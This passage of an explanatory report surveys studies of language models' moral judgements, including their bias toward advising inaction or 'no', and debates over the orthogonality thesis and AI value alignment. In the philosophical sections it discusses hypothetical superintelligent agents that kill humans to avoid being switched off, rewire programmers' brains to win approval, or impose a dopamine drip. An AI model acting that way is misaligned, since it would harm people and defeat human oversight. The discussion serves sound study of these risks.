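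This changed within half a year. In July, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16 per cent for that model. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The standard harness score is the one to compare with other models. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, so a low score on these games doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks a concept such as "object" or "goal".

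The September scores are good evidence that a system without an infancy can cope with a small, unfamiliar world, although the March scores alone would have suggested otherwise. They are weaker evidence that a model has an infant's concepts. A network that adds numbers by turning angles gets the right answers by a method few people would use, and a model could likewise track the objects in a game in its own way.

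The puzzles also leave out most of what this report calls common sense, such as recognising that someone is hungry, embarrassed or late. Chollet chose to test the kind of knowledge on which people differ least, so a system could get a perfect score and still make a social mistake like throwing away the host's cake.

### When one word changes

Language models get some questions wrong that people find trivial, because the questions closely resemble familiar ones. Psychologists test children's understanding of other minds with stories about closed containers. A character who hasn't looked inside a box will believe its label, even if the label is wrong. In 2024 Kosinski claimed that language models answered such questions about as well as nine-year-olds. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites a reply by Hu and others, who made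 small changes to the stories, such as describing the container as transparent so that the character could see what was in it. Models failed to account for the change and gave absurd answers.

Schröder and colleagues looked for the same weakness in moral judgement, where models had seemed to match people very closely. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 actions, from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone, and people's average ratings. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the sentence looked similar but had a different meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

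| Action, with the change | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closing the lift on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

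On average, the change moved people's ratings by 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. Ratings from Llama 3.1, a larger open model from Meta, moved by 1.2 points, as did those from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more for the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 for the altered ones.

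The high correlations for the original scenarios are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because nearly all 30 actions are clearly good or clearly bad, with average human ratings close to +3 or −3. A rater who ignored degree and gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also correlate with these averages at 0.99. Dillion's larger set included milder actions, so its correlation of 0.95 was probably harder to achieve. Ratings for the altered scenarios are closer to the middle of the scale, which makes a high correlation harder to achieve and explains part of the drop, but it can't explain why the model judges a shave to be wrong.

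Correlation also doesn't measure how extreme the models' judgements are. People rated executing a squad of surrendering troops −2.5 on average, and their ratings varied widely, while GPT-4o-mini rated it −4 every time. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found a similar pattern in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but were more uncompromising about them.

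In the shaving case, GPT-4o-mini probably rated a more likely sentence than the one it was given. A moral disagreement would be an odd explanation, since its training data surely included text showing that barbers are harmless. The instructions warned that some sentences would look strange and that this was not a mistake, and people's ratings reflected this warning more than the model's did. Asking the model to describe what happened before rating it would test this explanation. All four models are now old, and the two whose ratings moved most in response to the changes suggest that the weakness is a matter of degree. Still, common sense includes noticing small differences in wording, such as the difference between a request to "clear the table" and one to "clean the table".

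### Doing nothing and saying no

People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger form of this bias in language models. They gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In 13 of the dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing. In the other nine, which set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, the models were more altruistic than people.

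A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". They tended to advise against doing something when asked whether to do it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. People's answers stayed fairly stable whichever way the question was worded. Both biases appeared again in everyday conflicts taken from an internet forum, such as whether to help a roommate.

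Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes how Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause of the two biases. A version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained did not show them, and neither did Centaur. The version that Meta had trained further as a chatbot showed both strongly, so human text alone does not seem to produce them. Raters who reward cautious answers one at a time may never see that the answers contradict each other.

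Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first question, he is waiting for instructions, and you must decide whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and you must decide whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will give the opposite answers. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen the deer's suffering in the first case and its death in the second.

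| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The two smallest Gemma and Llama models gave consistent answers less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The larger model did better in all three families. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite fault and often recommended acting in both cases. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced double refusals, but some models then shifted towards recommending action regardless of the case.

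These rates exaggerate how often a user would meet the problem. Lee and colleagues selected the 218 pairs because models playing followers of different moral theories disagreed about them. The average rate of double refusals was 30 per cent on those pairs, but 17 per cent on pairs drawn at random from the full collection. Their method also cannot separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, because "no" means doing nothing in both questions. No people answered these questions, so we don't know how many would also have said "no" to both questions about the deer.

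### Whose judgements do models share?

The people in most of these comparisons live in the United States. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared models with people elsewhere. The models' answers to psychological tests most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The more a population differed culturally from these societies, the less its answers resembled the models', with a correlation of −0.70. Atari and colleagues attribute this to training text that captures only part of the world's psychological diversity.

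Newer studies find the same lean. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answered a values survey as a "typical person" gave answers similar to those of Catholic European countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned one model in many languages. Its moral evaluations varied with the language, but they still matched WEIRD countries best and did not reproduce the real differences between nations, so writing in Arabic is not enough to get the judgements of an Arab country.

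Models also make mistakes in judging what other people believe, the ability that the awareness score measures. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports research by Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, who asked several OpenAI models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a survey about morality. They compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated the moral concerns of Americans, Canadians and Australians and underestimated those of Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians. The pattern was the same when the questions were in local languages and when the survey was based on a different theory of morality. Atari points out that people misjudge distant groups in much the same way. American liberals and conservatives also misjudge each other's values.

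Researchers disagree about the cause. If training text were responsible, models trained on more text from another culture should express values closer to that culture's. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, did not move towards Arab values, and that three Chinese models in the Qwen2.5 family were also clearly on the Western side of the map. The paper attributes this more to the test, which consists of ten survey questions in English whose answers researchers reduce to two numbers. This is a good reason for caution about the map, but it does not explain the results of Zewail and colleagues, who used other surveys and several languages. Post-training by Western companies and raters could also shift models trained on different text in the same direction.

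"Western" is a crude label. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) ranks ten countries by how individualist their people's survey answers are. Japan ranks highest, above the United States, and South Korea is almost level with Germany. A model that gave Japanese users advice about duty to the group, because texts describe Japan as collectivist, could be wrong about those users' values.

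The skew can't explain the results of Nguyen and colleagues, because their raters were Americans. On this evidence, most models' judgements are closer to those of Americans than to those of Moroccans, but the models agree with the American majority less often than the median American does.

### Human disagreement or a different kind of mind?

Many of the differences between models and the average person also exist among people. Cultures differ over what is rude, and many people would rather do nothing than risk doing harm. If a model's answers stayed within the range of human answers, we could treat it as a respondent with somewhat unusual opinions.

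But a person with unusual opinions usually keeps them when a questionnaire's layout changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold up, because the layout had influenced the answers. This and the leaning towards "no" suggest that some of the answers were not opinions about the dilemma. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, models sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences and picked an option only when the researchers asked again.

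Models' answers also vary too little. People disagree about whether a guest should offer to wash up, and a sensible host knows that they do. Many of the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested put nearly all their probability on one answer, even for statements that divided people almost evenly. In the survey study that placed models among Catholic Europeans, the models' answers were far more concentrated than those of real people. So a model can be close to the human average and still be a very unlikely member of the human population.

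These oddities do not all come from the lack of a human past. Cheung and colleagues traced two of them to chatbot training, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the same stage narrows the range of answers. Developers could change that stage without giving a model a body or a childhood. The failure to respond to small changes of wording looks more like a limit of learning from text, and the larger models in these studies did better on this. Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible procedure can learn, from observed behaviour alone, to respond as people do to every possible input. Some failures will therefore remain, but the proof does not establish how common they are or whether anyone will encounter them in everyday life.

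The errors therefore look like those of a different kind of system whose judgements are mostly human. When a model and a person disagree about washing up, the model's judgement is usually one that some people share. The model is foreign in that it can reverse that judgement because of a label, or fail to reverse it when "shame" becomes "shave". This can be worse than a strange opinion for someone who relies on a model's advice, because we know how to allow for a friend who is too strict about manners but have little practice with one whose strictness depends on how we phrase the question. Most of the evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and the rise in the ARC scores shows how quickly such findings can go out of date.

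## Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

An AI could agree with us about what a considerate guest would do without aiming to be considerate. According to the orthogonality thesis, this could remain true however intelligent the AI became. Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two orthogonal axes of a graph. Each point on the graph is a possible agent, and a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.

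Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which doesn't include wisdom or kindness. He says "more or less" any goal because a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what it wants. But he allows impossible goals, since an agent can still try to disprove a law of logic.

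People often run three claims together when they discuss the thesis:

- Possibility: a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
- No extra cost: an agent with a strange goal would not need more intelligence, or a more twisted mind, than one with an ordinary goal.
- Likelihood: real training will probably produce an AI with a strange or harmful goal.

The thesis includes only the claims about possibility and difficulty, which Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* calls its weak and strong forms. To explain the strong form, he imagines aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and we would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. The strong form would be false if such an agent had to be stupid in some way to avoid noticing that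 paperclips are pointless.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not mean that it is easy in practice to give an AI any particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that any method of making AIs will instil some preferences more easily than others. They expect training to produce strange goals, but they argue for this separately.

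### Hume on belief and desire

The thesis resembles the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Believing that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an AI could learn everything about people, including what they call good, without acquiring any motive from it. Followers of Immanuel Kant disagree. According to Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?*, they hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge.

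Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, in any of three ways:

1. Some beliefs can motivate by themselves, but a strong enough desire outweighs them. Someone may believe that she ought to go home and stay at the party because she badly wants to.
2. Some beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, but an agent can be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.
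3. An agent could be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still steer towards a goal.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that these are only possible beliefs, each of which might be false. This is fair, but the thesis holds if any one of them is true.

### Two robots and half a cake

Decision theory describes an agent's choices with a formula that keeps predictions and goals apart. The agent considers each action a that it could take and picks the one with the highest value of

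sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o).

Here P(o | a) is the probability that the agent assigns to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o), the utility of o, measures how much the agent wants o.

Suppose two kitchen robots make exactly the same predictions and have to decide what to do with half a cake. One is generous and wants people to enjoy their food. The other is tidy and wants as little as possible left in the kitchen.

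| Outcome | Probability if the robot keeps the cake | Probability if it bins the cake | Utility for the generous robot | Utility for the tidy robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone eats it tomorrow | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| It goes mouldy in the fridge | 0.2 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| It is gone tonight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the generous robot, keeping the cake is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and binning it is worth 0, so it puts the cake in the fridge. For the tidy robot, keeping the cake is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.8, so it bins the cake.

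Both robots then learn from the calendar that the family is leaving in the morning for two weeks, so the chance that anyone will eat the cake falls to 10 per cent. Keeping it is now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 to the generous robot, so it throws the cake out too. Better predictions have changed this robot's action but not its goal. The tidy robot might learn to predict the host's disappointment better than the host can, but this would not make it keep a cake unless disappointment lowered its utility.

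The formula assumes that an agent's predictions (P) and goals (U) are separate parts, so we can replace U and leave P alone. This makes the thesis look almost obvious, but Armstrong notes that neural networks and people are not utility-based in this way. Training adjusts a network's parameters together, and there may be no group of them that holds only its goals. Defenders of the thesis therefore need arguments that do not rely on swapping one U for another.

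### Building an agent with a strange goal

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who has to sell huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes to feed their family. Boredom won't make this person quit unless some other work would also feed the family. They argue that the reasoning the person uses to make cubes efficiently could directly control another mind's actions, with no family or wages involved. That mind might predict exactly what we would find funny and get full marks on a written ethics exam, but its actions would depend only on which option makes the most cubes.

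Armstrong asks what would follow if no efficient agent could have some goal G. No kind of training or evolution could then produce an efficient agent with G, and a society desperate to design one would fail even with a million years and enormous resources. He finds this extraordinary, especially since people, who have included saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, have had such varied goals. If we could build an AI with a person's abilities, we could presumably give it any goal that some person has had.

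People pursue an even wider range of goals as means to something else. They fill in forms, walk dogs and put sharks into tanks because someone pays or threatens them. Armstrong suggests building a single AI with one part that makes threats and another that obeys them. The threatening part could be quite simple, since it only has to check progress towards the goal and punish failure. This is a doubtful example of a strange final goal, because the obedient part's final goal is still only to avoid punishment, and it might try to fool the threatening part. Armstrong replies that a humanlike obedient part would soon adopt the assigned goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors.

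His best argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. We could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask the oracle about its options and choose the one that best serves G. Together they would act as a superintelligent agent with goal G, though the human-level AI would still have to think of the right questions. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions, so opponents of the thesis would have to explain why nobody could give that ability to an agent with a different goal.

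Armstrong also considers the claim that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. Developers who expected this and disliked those goals would do everything they could to prevent it. If they failed, accidents and faulty designs might also produce a wider variety of goals than they had intended. He admits that his arguments are weaker against the more modest claim that we could not build a superintelligence with certain goals.

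A particular design can rule out particular goals. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It can care only about what it receives through its senses, such as a reward signal, so it could not easily adopt the goal of creating huge diamonds. Yudkowsky claims only that for each achievable goal, some design would pursue it. This claim leaves open which goals a trained neural network can have.

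### Would an intelligent agent think again?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but deny that it helps to show that AI could wipe us out. The usual argument combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon take this premise to be about general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities. These include stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing, as when we leave a chess game because something more important has come up. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do this too, so we can't assume that the thesis holds for it.

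Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, it realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it never concludes that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that can think widely enough to plan a murder would not also question its goal.

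In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the program can consider all these thoughts without accepting them. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. To an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins". So if keeping a promise would not change the number of wins, the agent will reject as false the claim that keeping it is better.

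Häggström also doubts that reflection would make such an agent change its goal. Suppose an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips would result from adopting each, so it should usually keep the one it has. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want the murders that would follow.

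An agent sometimes has reason to change its goals. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI can read the code of an agent that wants paperclips, and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the agent obeys, it will get 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The agent obeys because doing so leads to more paperclips. Bostrom notes that an agent might also change its goals to win the trust of others, or because it already wanted to become more compassionate. With such cases in mind, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), distinguish two readings of the thesis. The first is that intelligence and a given goal can go together in every environment, and the second is that they can do so in at least one. The exceptions are a problem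 only for the first reading.

Häggström's answer works well for an agent that has a single clear goal from the start. Müller and Cannon have in mind an agent more like a person, who has many vague aims and may find on reflection that she no longer cares about one. Häggström sees this flexibility as a sign that people are confused about what they want. But a trained network may be confused in the same way, and some very intelligent systems might then revise their goals as people do. The thesis can allow for this, because it requires only that other intelligent agents would not revise theirs.

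### Would it discover moral facts?

Reflection might have more effect if there were moral facts to discover. Moral realists think there are, and that these facts do not depend on what anyone wants. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers two reasons to expect a superintelligence to have good goals. One is that intelligence and moral reasoning may depend on each other. Smarter people usually learn and reason better, and this should apply to morality too. In a summary of the paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis.

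Armstrong, by contrast, says that the ethics of famous scientists have been "all over the map". His examples of evil behaviour include the physicist Philipp Lenard and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs by post. But all these scientists had human brains and upbringings, so we can learn little from them about an AI with neither. Dung replies that the argument rests on a misreading of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. Moral reasoning is a skill that an agent can use for many purposes. A swindler, for example, may understand very well what his victims think is fair.

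The other reason combines moral realism with moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. Häggström points out that this argument requires three things to be true: there are moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gives the first a probability of 0.7, the second 0.7 if the first is true, and the third 0.7 if both are true should give the combination a probability of 0.7³, or about 0.34.

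Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent might be excellent at planning but lack some other ability needed to understand those facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

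Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" leaves out whatever would make an agent moral, so this reply may look like a trick with definitions. Yudkowsky answers that we should care about what an agent can do. If it could build structures around stars to capture their energy, refusing to call it intelligent would not make us safer. The definition would matter only if agents that lacked moral understanding were also worse at something else, such as predicting people. Even if McDowell is right that someone unmoved by a friend's trouble sees it less fully, that person might still correctly predict what a kind person will do.

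Dung also argues that the objection from internalism rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies. Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions that people may confuse. In the common one, when I call an act right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me. An AI that wasn't motivated could then know which acts people call right without sincerely calling them right itself. In the other version, what is right must motivate every being that understands it, and only this version contradicts the thesis.

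A superintelligence that acted on moral facts might not be good for us either. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. If so, a superintelligence might turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure, and human brains are poorly suited to that. *What might superintelligences value?* warns that a system designed to be friendly could one day discover a higher purpose in which we don't matter.

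### Can we separate goals from beliefs?

Other critics question whether intelligence and goals can vary separately. The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that a superintelligence would have to learn any complex goal, and would therefore have to reason about its goals. If a guest wants more wine but has to drive home, for example, an agent with the goal "be a good host" has to work out how hospitality fits with safety, honesty and the guest's own plans. Petersen thinks that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning could turn out to be ethical.

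This is plausible for an agent that starts with many human aims. But coherence doesn't always favor one set of goals over another, since a cruel person's aims may fit together as well as a kind person's. The argument also gives no reason to expect change in an agent that only wants to count grains of sand, because an agent with such a simple goal has very little to reconcile.

According to another view, the relation between intelligence and goals is oblique, meaning that intelligence affects which goals an agent can have but does not lead every agent to the same one. Goals depend on concepts, and learning changes concepts. A doctor who wanted to balance her patients' four humours would need a new goal once she learned that humours do not exist, but the discovery would not determine which one. She might decide that she had wanted healthy patients all along or, if she simply enjoyed restoring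 balance, look for something else to balance.

Even in decision theory, an agent's choices do not always reveal which part of its behaviour comes from beliefs and which from goals. Suppose one host thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a guest will come back for the cake, and values having it ready at 10. This adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the value of keeping the cake. Another host thinks the chance is 50 per cent but values having it ready at only 4, which also adds 2. If we also adjust their utilities for the case where no guest returns, so that probability times utility is again the same for both, the two hosts will always make the same choice about the cake. We could ask them for their predictions, but we could not tell them apart by their actions alone.

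These points count more against the claim about difficulty than against the claim about possibility. A sand-counting agent may still be possible even if most agents' goals shift as they learn. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form would fail if agents with some goals had special difficulty working out how to keep pursuing them. He reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the idea that only some goals remain stable in powerful agents that reflect on themselves. The stable goals might not include ones that are good for people, so it might not be good news if the thesis were false.

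### Would a single goal paralyse an agent?

Heylighen argues that separating intelligence from values would bring back the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant without checking everything. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. An AI writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words faces 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. The problem is worse in the real world, where there is no limit to what could happen next. An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to think of rust, termites, tree roots and much else. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but brings rust.

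Heylighen thinks people and language models avoid the frame problem because many values direct their attention. He argues that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because that is a wildly implausible next step by the standards it learned from human text. He also argues that forcing a model to maximise a single quantity would make it less flexible and creative, and so worse even at that goal.

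This is a good objection to an agent that tries to examine every possibility, but the thesis doesn't require one. The formula for choosing defines which action is best and leaves open how an agent looks for it. AlphaZero's only goal was to win at chess, yet it learned which moves deserved attention without human values to guide it. Heylighen uses "values" both for this sense of what is relevant and for concerns such as kindness. An agent needs a sense of what is relevant to act intelligently, but it can have one without concerns such as kindness, as AlphaZero did.

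Heylighen could reply that chess has fixed rules, and that only evolution or a vast body of human text provides a sense of relevance wide enough for everyday life. That may be true of the systems we know how to build. But an agent can use a human sense of relevance for other purposes, as a burglar does when he works out when a family will be on holiday and where they hide the spare key. Heylighen gives some reason to expect human values in a model trained on human text, but he does not show that an intelligent agent must have them.

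### What the thesis says about likelihood

These objections therefore do not refute the claim about possibility, unless there are moral facts that every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn and has to obey. The claim about difficulty is plausible for agents with a separate utility function and remains open for trained networks.

Neither claim tells us how likely a strange goal is. Let G be a particular goal and I the fact that a system is highly intelligent. By Bayes' rule,

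P(G | I) = P(G) × P(I | G) ÷ P(I).

Suppose a system is equally likely to become highly intelligent whatever its goal. Then P(I | G) equals P(I), so the two cancel out and P(G | I) = P(G). We would learn nothing about a system's goal from its being highly intelligent. But we would still need to know P(G), which depends on how developers made the system. If they nearly always gave their systems the goals they intended, P(G) would be low for strange goals.

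Intelligence and goals could also be connected in practice. Developers who can make a system very capable may also be the best at shaping its goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests several other possible connections. For example, the easiest route to AI might be to copy evolved brains, or a system might need some real sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well. The essay takes no position on how likely these are.

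The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In one informal poll described in the essay, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and some people may have misread the question, according to the essay.

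Häggström describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent that revises its goal could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is true, it can settle on only one. There might instead be a moderate number of stable goals, and an agent that starts near one would revise its goal toward it. Developers would then have to find out which stable goals are good for people and start the AI close enough to one of them.

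*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) rightly draws only a modest conclusion from the thesis, that an AI's skill at finding means to its ends does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. Yudkowsky thinks the thesis also supports the more hopeful claim that it is possible to build an AI that is nice to people. But if developers try and fail, intelligence alone will not make the AI nice.

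## Does a model that knows what people value act on it?

If the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent could know everything about human values and still not care about them. Before language models, people could only argue about whether real AI systems would be like this. Much of the argument concerned an imaginary machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward.

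### The genie that knows what we meant

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called such stories incoherent. The machine has to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that kindness may require doing something to people violently against their will. If a person proposed this, he wrote, most of us would question that person's sanity. His argument does not assume that the machine shares our morals, only that it is consistent:

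1. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken and its designers may have made errors.
2. Its programmers tell it that the drip is an example of such an error.
3. It will go ahead only if it treats its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
4. No coherent mind could combine this doctrine with the knowledge in step 1.

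Loosemore thought his opponents were picturing an AI that reasons from explicit statements and maximises a single quantity. People instead satisfy many weak constraints at once, so no single mistake decides what they do. He pointed out that about seven billion minds worked this way and none worked like the AI his opponents pictured. He expected such an AI to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself to use many weak constraints instead.

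Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the best-known answer to this kind of argument. His slogan was that the genie knows but doesn't care. He argued that a superintelligence might understand its programmers' wishes better than they do, but it would keep pursuing the goals they gave it earlier, when they understood their own values imperfectly, however much it learned.

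Whether the programmers' protest matters depends on the machine's goal. Suppose the goal is to do what they meant, and the machine values the drip at 100 if they meant it and −1,000 if they did not, and values dropping the plan at 0. If it is 95 per cent sure that they meant it, the plan is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so it goes ahead. If their protest lowers its confidence to 90 per cent, the plan is worth 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 1,000 = −10, so it stops. Loosemore is right about this machine, but Bensinger is right about one whose goal is simply to produce as much pleasure as possible. The protest gives that machine no reason to think that the drip will fail to produce pleasure, so it can admit that it is fallible and still carry on.

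Loosemore also suggested adding code that checks each plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky had already objected that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why it would do that before checking with them. It might if approval is one more result it tries to bring about, since rewiring brains may be an efficient way to get it. But if the machine must not act without asking, it has to ask about the rewiring too.

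### Language models reopen the dispute

Loosemore's preferred design resembles today's systems better than his opponents' did. A language model weighs a huge number of learned associations, and it would not interpret "clear the table" as permission to tip the plates onto the floor. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) contends that this success should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. It separates three problems:

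- Understanding. The AI can predict what people value.
- Specification. People have a function they can consult, which judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
- Caring. The AI acts on those values.

Barnett claims that MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard to specify what people value, as well as to make an AI care about it. He stresses that he does not accuse them of expecting AI to fail at understanding. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie flings her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, usually does what people intend. People can also ask it which outcomes are good and get answers in plain words,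 which Barnett thought were about as reliable as an average person's.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict people's approval. He had stressed the complexity of wishes because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences. Another critic compared consulting GPT-4 with dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good. The critic argued that this too takes only a few lines of code, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model's knowledge could be part of the system that makes the decision.

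Yudkowsky also doubted that human writing contains the values he would want an AI to have, such as accepting correction and avoiding large side effects. He thinks people do not have these values themselves. A commenter objected that people do write about such things. This seems right, since any new employee knows what it means to stop when the manager says so, even if few would accept having their characters rewritten.

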